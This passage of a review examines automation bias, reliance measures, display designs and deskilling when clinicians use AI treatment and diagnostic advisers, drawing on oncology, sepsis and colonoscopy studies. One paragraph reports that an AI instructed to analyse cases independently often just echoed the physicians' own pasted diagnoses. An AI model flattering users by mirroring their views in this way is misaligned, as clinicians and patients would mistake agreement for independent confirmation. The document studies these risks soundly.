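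The clinicians varied widely in how often they changed a dose. For lung cancer, two of the nine never did, while at least one changed every dose. Niraula and colleagues conclude that clinicians moved towards the AI only when they agreed with it and thought a change necessary. That may be true, but nobody knows which dose would have been best for each patient, so the changes could include both corrections and errors. The clinicians also agreed with each other more after seeing the AI's advice. At a tumour board, such agreement would be weaker evidence than it looks, because the members would not have reached their views independently.

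### Measuring reliance on right and wrong advice

When researchers know the right answers, they can use two measures to separate useful reliance on AI from harmful reliance. Among cases where the clinician was wrong at first and the AI was right, relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share in which the clinician switched to the AI's answer. Among cases where the clinician was right at first and the AI was wrong, relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which the clinician kept the right answer. Ideally both would be 100%.

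Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used both measures to test CORA, a system that answers medical questions and cites passages from guidelines and textbooks. The participants were 46 physicians working in dermatology, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each physician received 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question alone, they saw CORA's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own.

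Across 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The table shows how they responded when their first answer differed from CORA's and one of the two was right.

| | RAIR (switched when CORA was right) | RSR (held firm when CORA was wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 110/171 = 64.3% | 31/48 = 64.6% |
| Physician judged that a source supported CORA | 93/121 = 76.9% | 8/23 = 34.8% |
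| Physician judged that no source did | 17/50 = 34.0% | 23/25 = 92.0% |

Chanda and colleagues describe the overall pattern as discriminating reliance. Blind deference would give a high RAIR and an RSR near zero. The switching rates support their description, since physicians switched in 64% of the cases where CORA was right and 35% of those where it was wrong. Random switching would have given equal rates.

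The physicians lost most of this ability to tell right answers from wrong ones when a source seemed to support CORA's answer. They then switched in 77% of the cases where CORA was right and 65% of those where it was wrong. A passage about the right disease and drug can look like support without showing that the answer is correct. An AI treatment adviser could mislead an oncologist in the same way by citing a genuine guideline passage that doesn't apply to the patient.

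The result does not prove that the citations caused the physicians to switch. The physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have been persuaded by the answer first and then rated the sources generously. Chanda and colleagues told them to judge the sources separately from the answer, but people may not be able to do this. The figures of 34.8% and 92.0% come from only 48 decisions, with 95% confidence intervals of 17% to 53% and 79% to 100%. The difference is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

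In this study, ignoring good advice lowered the physicians' scores more than accepting bad advice did. They rejected 61 right answers from CORA and gave up 17 of their own right answers for its wrong ones. They also abandoned six right answers that CORA had agreed with. The counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so a physician who copied all its answers would have scored higher than the physicians averaged with its help.

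That comparison favours the software, because Chanda and colleagues used only questions for which CORA had classed its sources as sufficient. Exam questions also contain all the facts needed to answer them, while patients' records often don't. The questions were about skin disease and included diagnosis as well as treatment, so the exact rates may not apply to cancer treatment.

### What self-reliance means for 1,000 patients

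Suppose an AI treatment adviser gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and the clinician alone would have been right in 60 of those 100 cases. With a relative self-reliance (RSR) of 35%, the clinician keeps 21 of the 60 correct plans and loses 39. With an RSR of 92%, the clinician keeps about 55. A concordance study would give the adviser the same score at either RSR, because the adviser makes the same errors.

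The example also needs the benefits of good advice. The net gain in correct plans is

RAIR × (cases where the clinician was wrong and the AI right) − (1 − RSR) × (cases where the clinician was right and the AI wrong)

Suppose the clinician alone would have been wrong in 150 of the other 900 cases. At the CORA study's rates for answers that seemed well supported, the clinician would correct 115 wrong plans and change 39 correct plans to wrong ones, a net gain of 76 correct plans. At the rates for answers that seemed unsupported, the clinician would correct 51 and change 5 to wrong ones, a net gain of 46.

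A hospital that tracked only the share of correct plans would prefer the net gain of 76 correct plans, although about eight times as many patients would lose a correct plan. That choice might be right, but not if the 39 new errors were much more serious than the 115 corrected ones. The CORA study did not grade errors by severity, so we can't tell from its figures whether the choice would be right for any real adviser.

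The balance also depends on who is using the software. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), taking more of the AI's advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when it is less accurate. The same readiness to defer could therefore help the patients of a general surgeon who rarely treats cancer and harm those of an experienced colorectal surgeon.

In the remaining 40 cases of the example, the clinician and the adviser are both wrong. RAIR and RSR exclude these cases, but the software may still do harm in them, because a clinician who had doubts about a plan may stop looking for a better one once the software recommends the same plan. A colleague at a tumour board might still object, but if the hospital has bypassed its board, probably nobody will.

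### Experiments in mammography and pathology

Most experiments on automation bias in cancer care concern diagnosis, where researchers can usually establish the right answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes one in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The effect might be smaller with real software, because researchers would not choose its errors.

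Errors of omission are harder to study, but Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied them in *Automation bias in action* with ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme. The readers examined 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze slightly less often on these cases.

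However, the readers did not simply copy the AI. When it wrongly flagged a healthy breast, they correctly dismissed the case more often than they had without it (39% compared with 21%). They may have become more reluctant to call anything cancer in the second round, which would also explain the missed cancers. The study can't rule this out because it had no group that read the cases twice without AI. Even so, the drop is a concern for treatment advice, because a surgeon who sees three warnings from an AI adviser may think there are only three problems.

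Wrong AI advice may reduce accuracy more among people with less training. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. Correct feedback raised it by 13.4 points overall. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), inaccurate AI advice reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy from 63% to 53%. Accuracy fell from 64% to 58% among physicians and from 68% to 45% among advanced practice providers, though the estimates for both groups are imprecise.

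Clinicians sometimes admit deferring to AI. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave their reasons for changing their assessments of mammograms after seeing AI output. When they changed a rating, they cited overlooked findings and greater trust in the AI than in their own judgement about equally often. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. An AI adviser could similarly make a doctor more confident in a treatment plan without adding any evidence for it.

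Other experiments have found much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of an AI system in which pathologists did worse by adopting a wrong AI answer in only 12 observations (0.2%). In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, experts replaced a correct judgement with the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%). The denominators of both percentages include every case in which the AI was right, so the results depend heavily on how accurate each AI was. They are not comparable with the RSR of 64.6% in the CORA study, which counts only cases where the physician was right and the AI was wrong.

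The 7% figure may also include some chance variation. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of a 25% threshold, and an expert who judges the same image twice may cross that threshold without influence from AI.

### Whether a group resists wrong advice better

A tumour board might resist wrong advice better than a single clinician, because only one member has to notice the error. But members might also assume the advice is sound because a colleague accepts it. Experiments with lay groups have found both patterns.

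Chiang and colleagues asked people recruited online to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, with the help of a real risk assessment program. Ninety-three participants worked alone, and 233 worked in 92 groups of two or three that discussed each case in a chatroom. The groups agreed with the program in 68% of the cases where it was wrong, compared with 53% for individuals. They also agreed with it more often when it was right, so their overall accuracy was about the same (57.8% and 55.3%).

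This may be because some groups, according to the chat logs, used the program's prediction as the starting point for discussion, and others used it as a tiebreaker when members disagreed. At a tumour board, a surgeon and an oncologist could likewise use the software to settle a dispute they ought to have argued out. But groups that correctly rejected the program's prediction were more confident than individuals who did so, which might make an override easier to defend.

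*Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) found less automation bias in groups than in people working alone. In the study, 46 master's students, working alone or in groups of four, solved 19 logic puzzles with a simulated AI that was right on 13 of them. Groups that discussed the puzzle before seeing the AI's answer showed less automation bias than groups that saw the answer first, but they also rejected more of the AI's correct answers and were slightly less accurate overall (75% compared with 79%). There were only six groups, or seven according to some of the paper's figures, so the comparison between the two types of group is weak.

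The difference between the two tasks may explain the conflicting results. In a logic puzzle, a student who finds the answer can usually prove it to the others. Nobody can prove that a defendant will reoffend, so a group has little evidence to challenge the program's prediction. Tumour boards face both kinds of question. In the prostate case from the OpenTumorBoard collection, the earlier dose of 71.8 gray could settle the argument. But a board can only predict whether a frail man would survive an operation, and it might defer to the software on that as readily as the online groups did.

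Wrong advice may be harder to resist when several AI systems agree on it. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz teams who had the right answer gave it up for wrong AI advice only 1.7% of the time, but did so more than 10% of the time when two AIs agreed on a wrong answer. Agreement may matter more than the number of advisers. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) compared panels of one, three and five AI advisers and found that larger panels did not consistently increase reliance. The effect of agreement is a further concern with simulated tumour boards, whose agents can easily agree on the same mistake.

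No published experiment appears to have given real tumour boards deliberately wrong treatment advice and counted how often they accepted it. The live trial in Mainz, *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, provides little evidence about automation bias because its rules allowed the board to change a decision only to correct an oversight.

In the most closely related study, *User perceptions of machine learning models as decision support*, Bräuner, Bruun and colleagues ran 16 simulated meetings with board members from colorectal cancer teams at four hospitals in Denmark and Norway. Each team discussed 24 past patients and assigned each to one of four groups by risk of death within a year of surgery. For half the patients, the team could see the risk group predicted by a model.

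The published case-by-case results show no sign that the teams deferred to the model. They chose a different risk group from the model's in 12 of 48 decisions when they could see its prediction, and in 7 of 48 when they could not. The difference could easily be due to chance. In interviews, the clinicians insisted on being free to overrule the software. But the model predicted risk rather than recommending treatment, and the researchers planted no errors in its predictions. The results are mildly reassuring about boards that discuss each case, but they don't show what happens when a board approves an AI's plan without discussion.

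## Ways of presenting advice that aim to reduce over-reliance

Designers of AI treatment advisers can change what clinicians see, and when, to make clinicians less likely to accept wrong advice. Such a change is useful only if clinicians don't also start rejecting much of the right advice. Suppose, in the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations, a new display raised relative self-reliance (RSR) from 35% to 65%. Clinicians would keep 18 more of their 60 correct plans. But if the display also lowered relative AI reliance (RAIR) from 77% to 65%, they would leave 18 more of their 150 wrong plans uncorrected, which would cancel the gain.

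Few experiments report both measures. Many only ask clinicians how much they trust the software.

### Source-linked claims

Atomic fact-checking splits an AI's recommendation into separate claims and links each to a guideline passage, so that a doctor can check them one at a time. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to medical questions in general. *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations for Oncology Decision Support* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of it on cancer treatment advice.

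The trial compared atomic fact-checking with a baseline and with more traditional explanations of advice. The 356 clinicians gave 7,476 trust ratings. The share expressing trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5% with fact-checking. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, was 0.94. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average rating with fact-checking would be higher than about 83% of the baseline ratings. The traditional explanations had smaller effects, with a d of 0.25 to 0.50.

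This is a large effect on trust, but the trial's abstract doesn't report trust in wrong recommendations separately. Suppose one recommendation in ten was wrong. Overall trust of 66.5% could then mean that clinicians trusted 74% of the right advice and none of the wrong advice, or 63% of the right advice and all of the wrong advice.

Trust ratings are also a poor guide to what clinicians do. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, the participants, mostly nurses, trusted wrong recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them.

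Guideline links also cannot show whether a recommendation applies to a particular patient. A linked passage can confirm that the guideline recommends radiotherapy before surgery for a stage III rectal tumour, but not that the 74-year-old man has such a tumour or is fit for the treatment.

*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea, showing doctors the searches and other tools that the software used. Three physicians compared the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model with and without its tools on 315 cases from exams, textbooks and similar sources. In treatment cases, they preferred the version with tools 89.6% of the time (103 of 115). One case involved a woman with poorly controlled asthma and a dangerously fast heartbeat. Without tools, the model recommended adenosine. With them, it found a guideline warning against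 adenosine in asthma, which a doctor could have looked up, and recommended verapamil.

Yan and colleagues report that the physicians still over-relied on some wrong answers. But they counted over-reliance whenever a physician ranked a wrong answer first out of three, and physicians had to rank one first even if all three were wrong. The study therefore can't show how often a physician would have acted on a wrong answer.

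Source links may make wrong advice harder to reject. In the CORA study, physicians gave up right answers far more often when a citation seemed to support the software's wrong one. Chanda and colleagues also cite earlier research in which even randomly chosen citations raised people's trust in AI answers. They suggest that software should warn users when its search found little, and should indicate whether a passage proves the answer or merely covers the same subject. They also propose an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with sources that support them, contradict them or are only on the same topic. Running this experiment with cancer treatment plans would be much more informative than another study measuring trust.

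### Explanations

Explanations, like citations, can mislead. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 111 medical students, misleading AI explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, describes a randomised experiment in which a biased model made clinicians less accurate and explanations did not fully offset the effect. Experienced doctors may still be better than students at spotting a bad explanation.

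These experiments were about diagnosis, but the same thing could happen with treatment. If the man's earlier radiotherapy is missing from his profile, a reader would need his old records to find the error in an explanation of why pelvic radiotherapy suits him.

### Whether the clinician or the AI goes first

A surgeon who writes down her own plan before seeing the AI's should be less likely to anchor on it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared two orders of work among 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. The physicians diagnosed written cases and proposed next steps with a customised version of GPT-4. The researchers randomly assigned sessions to one of the two orders. In one, 27 physicians could see the AI's analysis from the start. In the other, 43 first answered using ordinary references, then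 saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers.

Physicians averaged 85% when the AI's advice came first and 82% when it came second, compared with 75% before any AI help. The difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians scored 8.9 points higher when the AI's advice came first (interval 1.1 to 16).

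The AI alone scored 87% or 90% (the paper gives both figures), so physicians did well by following it, and any arrangement that encouraged them to do so would have looked good. This may explain why the result seems to contradict the usual advice that the clinician should go first. Going first ought to protect the clinician when the AI is wrong, but Everett and colleagues don't report separate results for those cases.

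The trial also showed that when physicians consulted the AI second, their own answers could influence its response. They pasted those answers into the software along with the case. The AI was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering them, but it often failed to do so. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them and 3% of the time when it had not. If a surgeon types in her plan to operate, the AI's agreement may therefore be very weak evidence that the plan is right.

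A hospital could avoid this by having the software finish its advice before anyone enters the surgeon's plan, and hiding the advice until she has recorded that plan. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* proposes recording the two judgements separately in this way, though only as a hypothesis to test.

Nobody seems to have randomised whether clinicians making cancer treatment decisions see an AI's advice before or after making their own choice. The radiotherapy specialists in the study by Niraula and colleagues all chose a dose before seeing the AI's, and the tumour boards in Manipal and Mainz also decided first. None of these studies had a comparison group that saw the AI's advice first.

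### Measuring influence with a recorded first opinion

Recording the clinician's opinion before showing the AI's advice lets a hospital measure the AI's influence, even if going first doesn't make clinicians more resistant to wrong advice. For each patient, the hospital then has the clinician's own plan, the AI's plan and the final plan. If the clinician and the AI differed and the final plan matches the AI's, the clinician probably switched because of the advice. Specialists who don't know which plan came from the AI can later judge which was better, and the hospital can use their verdicts to calculate RAIR and RSR.

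If surgeons didn't record a plan before seeing the AI's advice, a trial could still estimate the advice's average effect by withholding it from some surgeons, but it couldn't show which patients' plans the advice had changed.

Everett and colleagues' trial recorded physicians' answers before and after they saw the AI's analysis, so it could count harm as well as benefit. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (about 8% of all cases). *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, a systematic review, describes a colon cancer study in which a tumour board reviewed the cases where it had disagreed with an AI. The board changed its recommendation in about half of them, or roughly 15% of all cases. All the changes concerned treatment after surgery for stage II disease. This was the only study in the review to report how often a board changed its mind, and it did not show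 whether the new plans were better.

Clinicians change some plans on a second look even without AI, so a hospital would need to have them reconsider a few cases without advice for comparison. Clinicians may also put less effort into a first plan if they know they will see the AI's plan afterwards.

### Forced reflection and displayed uncertainty

Recording a plan first is one way to force clinicians to think before they see advice. The best-known test of such measures used lay people. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people recruited online to look at photographs of meals, find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

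Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw them only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The table shows how often participants found the right ingredient.

| | When the AI was wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 56% |
| Forced reflection | 27% | 57% |

Forced reflection greatly improved people's answers when the AI was wrong, without lowering their overall accuracy. But people who were made to reflect still did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. The three kinds of forced reflection did not differ significantly in effect, so there is no sign that answering first works better than a simple delay.

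Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. They also rated forced reflection as more complex than seeing the suggestion immediately. Doctors may be even less patient, because a 30-second wait for each of 60 patients would add half an hour to a tumour board meeting. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians took about a minute longer per case when they assessed it before seeing the AI's output, though the difference could be due to chance.

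Buçinca and colleagues also tested whether showing the AI's uncertainty helped. Some of the people who saw suggestions at once also saw the AI's percentage confidence when it was unsure, but they did not do significantly better than those who saw only the explanation. A surgeon might make better use of such a figure than someone choosing ingredients online, but only if the software's confidence is lower when it is wrong. Software working from an incomplete record may report high confidence because its estimate doesn't account for the missing information.

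Warnings also lose their value if they appear too often. Suppose an adviser marks 30 of 60 recommendations as uncertain and six of the 60 are wrong. At least 24 of the warnings would be false alarms, and a busy surgeon would probably stop reading the warnings. Nobody seems to have measured how often doctors ignore such warnings from an AI treatment adviser.

### Predictions in place of recommendations

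An AI adviser could predict survival and side effects under each treatment and leave the choice to the doctor and patient. *A Thorough Review of the Clinical Applications of Artificial Intelligence* lists a 2022 lung cancer study of 257 patients and nine specialists, which concluded that AI can support shared decisions by presenting the harms and benefits of several treatments. Such predictions could help the man with the rectal tumour weigh a longer life against a permanent stoma, whereas a bare recommendation to operate would not.

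Showing predictions without a recommendation may do little to reduce over-reliance. In Hussain and colleagues' myeloma study, predictions alone often led most physicians to switch treatments, and disclosing gaps in the model's training data usually changed few minds. The colorectal teams in Bräuner and colleagues' study showed no sign of deferring to predicted risks, but they had no treatment to choose. When an adviser predicts longer survival with one treatment, most doctors will reasonably read that as a recommendation.

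### Several options in place of one

The strongest experiment on how to present treatment advice comes from intensive care. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical-care physicians up to six difficult cases each of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each case, the physicians chose a combination of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Five experts had already rated every possible choice.

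The researchers randomly assigned each physician one of three kinds of advice and withheld it in one of that physician's cases. The advice came from a real model that performed well on past patients overall but poorly on cases like these. The table shows how often physicians chose a top-rated treatment, and how often they would have done so by always following the advice.

| Advice shown | Chose a top-rated treatment | Expected if they always followed the advice |
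|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

In one experiment, physicians who saw a single recommendation made the best decisions, although many designers would expect that format to produce the most blind agreement. Their decisions were significantly better only than those of physicians who were shown options to avoid. No kind of advice differed significantly from no advice, so the experiment doesn't show that any of them helped.

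Physicians who saw a single recommendation over-relied on it to some extent. They chose exactly the recommended plan 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% without advice, and this increase was about as large when the advice was poor. But with poor advice they also seemed more likely to choose a neighbouring plan, for example by accepting the recommended fluids but changing the vasopressors. These plans were often better than the recommended one.

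Physicians who saw a list of several options chose one of them more often than without advice, and showed no sign that they could tell good lists from bad. One physician wrote that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Physicians who saw a list of options to avoid sometimes rejected good treatments. When that list was poor, they chose a treatment on it only 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without advice.

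The result probably applies better to cancer decisions that allow partial acceptance of the advice than to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to operate on a frail patient. An oncologist can accept a proposed drug but lower the dose, much as these physicians adjusted the vasopressors.

Doctors may also reject advice because it departs from what they already do. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), an earlier study of AI advice on sepsis, eight clinicians expected the AI's advice to match the guidelines. Doctors who expect this will catch some bad advice but also reject good advice for patients whom the guidelines fit poorly.

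### Training

Teaching doctors about AI does not seem to be enough to prevent automation bias. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six invented diagnostic cases, with the option of consulting ChatGPT's suggestions. One group was given error-free suggestions, while the other was given suggestions in which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and those who received flawed suggestions scored significantly lower.

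Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much the course helped. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. Because no group worked without AI, part of the gap may also come from correct advice helping the error-free group.

Practice in catching errors might work better than general teaching. The review of AI in sepsis care recommends simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice, and a pause whenever AI advice conflicts with the doctor's bedside findings. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a simulation that could serve as a model. In it, an AI tool sometimes gives unsafe advice, such as sharply raising the vasopressor dose of a patient whose blood pressure is already high, and researchers observe whether the doctor rejects the advice or asks a senior colleague for help.

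A tumour board could practise on old cases with a wrong stage or a missing course of radiotherapy. The exercise should also include plenty of sound advice, or board members may learn to reject whatever the software proposes.

### Evidence from treatment decisions

No measure has yet been shown to help cancer clinicians reject wrong treatment advice while still accepting right advice. Atomic fact-checking has been tested on cancer treatment, but the reported benefit is greater trust. Varying the number of options shown has been tested on treatment decisions in sepsis, with advice that was often poor, and no format clearly beat having no advice. The evidence on explanations, the order of work and training comes mainly from diagnosis. Forced reflection and displayed uncertainty have been tested on lay people choosing ingredients.

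Recording the clinician's plan before showing the AI's advice is probably still the best choice for a hospital that uses an AI adviser. It adds little work where the doctor has to form a plan anyway, and it lets the hospital see how often the software changes treatment. The other measures are worth trying once the hospital can tell whether they work.

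## Loss of skill among clinicians who rely on AI

Recording a surgeon's own plan before she sees the AI's advice protects patients only if she can still plan well. Some years of using an AI treatment adviser may weaken that ability (deskilling), and a trainee who uses one from the start might never develop it (never-skilling). The best evidence on whether this happens comes from studies of doctors looking for bowel polyps rather than choosing cancer treatments.

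### How relying on a tool can weaken a skill

A surgeon planning treatment for the 74-year-old man with the rectal tumour has to recall the guideline, weigh radiotherapy against immediate surgery, and commit to an answer. If software has already drafted the plan, she only has to recognise that it looks sensible. *Ontological deskilling* (Germenis, 2026) summarises earlier work that describes this as a shift from doing a task to monitoring it that leaves everyone with less practice and trainees with less correction.

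Surgeons who rely on the software lose feedback as well as practice. A colleague can correct a plan that a surgeon has stated, but if she only approves the software's plan, no one, including her, finds out what she would have done.

Clinicians who rely on AI may also become less attentive. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, describes an eye-tracking study in which viewers' eyes travelled a shorter distance over colonoscopy video when detection software was on. The software marks suspected polyps on the screen, so a viewer can wait for the marks instead of searching. Similarly, a doctor used to an AI adviser's warnings might wait for them instead of searching a pathology report for problems.

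Each act of delegation may be reasonable, but *AI as Teammate* (2026) argues that skill erodes as these acts accumulate. It also considers deskilling the easiest of these risks to detect, because people start failing assessments they used to pass, and in principle the easiest to reverse, because renewed practice should help. Detection requires someone to run an assessment, however, and there is no agreed assessment for treatment decisions.

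### Skills that doctors can afford to lose

Losing a skill isn't always harmful. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about a Polish colonoscopy study, prefer the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and focus on something else. An endoscopist with detection software might scan each image less closely and take more care to expose the whole lining of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills people need when the software is absent, degraded or wrong.

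By that standard, an oncologist who can no longer calculate a drug dose by hand has probably lost little, but her patients do depend on her ability to tell when they are too frail for the drug.

Never-skilling is harder to notice than deskilling because the trainee has no earlier performance to compare with. Nan Liu and his team think it happens in three ways (Cottingham, 2026). The AI may supply the answers, so that students never develop their own reasoning. Students may not learn when to trust an answer and when to check it, or they may stop noticing that they are unsure.

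Senior doctors can be affected too. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that a clinician with long general experience can still be a beginner with a particular kind of case. If a new cancer drug arrives after a hospital has adopted an adviser, even the hospital's most experienced oncologists may never have chosen that drug without the adviser's help. Germenis describes a related problem that would exist without any adviser. Genetic testing keeps dividing old disease categories into new treatment groups, so a doctor may keep all the skills she was taught and find that they no longer fit her patients.

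Clinicians can also learn the wrong thing from an AI, which *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls mis-skilling. For example, a trainee in South Korea who took Watson's advice on colorectal cancer as the standard of care would have learned to use outdated chemotherapy.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The main evidence for deskilling in medicine comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Endoscopists look for and remove adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Their adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

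Four Polish colonoscopy centres introduced AI detection software between 25 November and 14 December 2021, as part of a trial in which the software was on for some dates and off for others. Budzyń and colleagues later used the centres' records to compare colonoscopies done without AI before and after the introduction, over periods of roughly three months each. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

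| | Before the AI arrived | After, with AI off | After, with AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% (226) | 22.4% (145) | 25.3% (186) |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 | – |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 | – |
| Colonoscopies that found cancer | 6 | 8 | – |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89). The rate fell at all four centres, and only four endoscopists improved.

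Detection of advanced adenomas and cancers did not fall, though the numbers are too small to be reassuring. The gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique explains in UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy* that cancers and large polyps are easier to see, so the doctors were probably missing mainly small growths.

In a companion commentary quoted in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, Omer Ahmad called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. It may be, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the software from the effects of everything else that changed that winter.

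### Objections to the Polish study

The last column of the table does not fit the deskilling explanation well. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before it was introduced. Detection software usually helps in randomised trials, and Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 such trials in which the detection rate was 44.7% with software and 36.7% without. If the Polish doctors had lost some skill and the software had made up for it, their rate with AI on should have been about 28.4% or higher. They may have lost more skill than the software could replace, the patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, or the difference may be due to chance.

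There is good reason to suspect that a change in who came for a colonoscopy affected the study's results. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see people from the waiting list. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, even without counting the first 100 at each centre. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, who suggests that the doctors may have been rushed or tired. That seems less likely because the extra patients at least partly replaced screening patients whom the study never counted, and the change in patients is the greater concern.

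The second group was slightly younger (median age 59, compared with 62), and adenomas are far more common after 60. It also had more men, who have more adenomas than women. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both, but they split age into only two bands, divided at 60, which can leave some of the effect of age uncorrected. Zhou adds that it is unclear from the paper whether every patient in the second group was randomly assigned to have no AI. The researchers also had no data on withdrawal times, meaning how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel.

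Some of the fall may be regression to the mean. The centre that started highest, at 39.7%, fell by 12.1 percentage points, while the two that started at about 22% fell by less. Siddique takes this as a sign that the best performers lose the most, but Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that an unusually good three months tends to be followed by an ordinary three months anyway.

Osmani also doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they changed their habits instead. If the result is real, this is probably the best explanation. The distinction makes no difference to a patient whose doctor looks less carefully on a day without AI, but a habit should be much easier to correct than a lost skill.

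In the published correspondence, Levartovsky and Kopylov were more worried about trainees, who might learn to look for the software's marks instead of polyps. They also noted that the study's detection rate left out serrated lesions, a less obvious kind of growth. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that the effect could be larger for those lesions, but described their study as a source of hypotheses and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

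### Later studies that found no lasting loss

A Norwegian trial has since found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had detection software, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Yuichi Mori was also senior author on the Polish study.

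| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise to 39.5% was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the software caused neither deskilling nor learning that lasted once it was removed. But the experienced group's odds ratio after removal was 0.93, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland.

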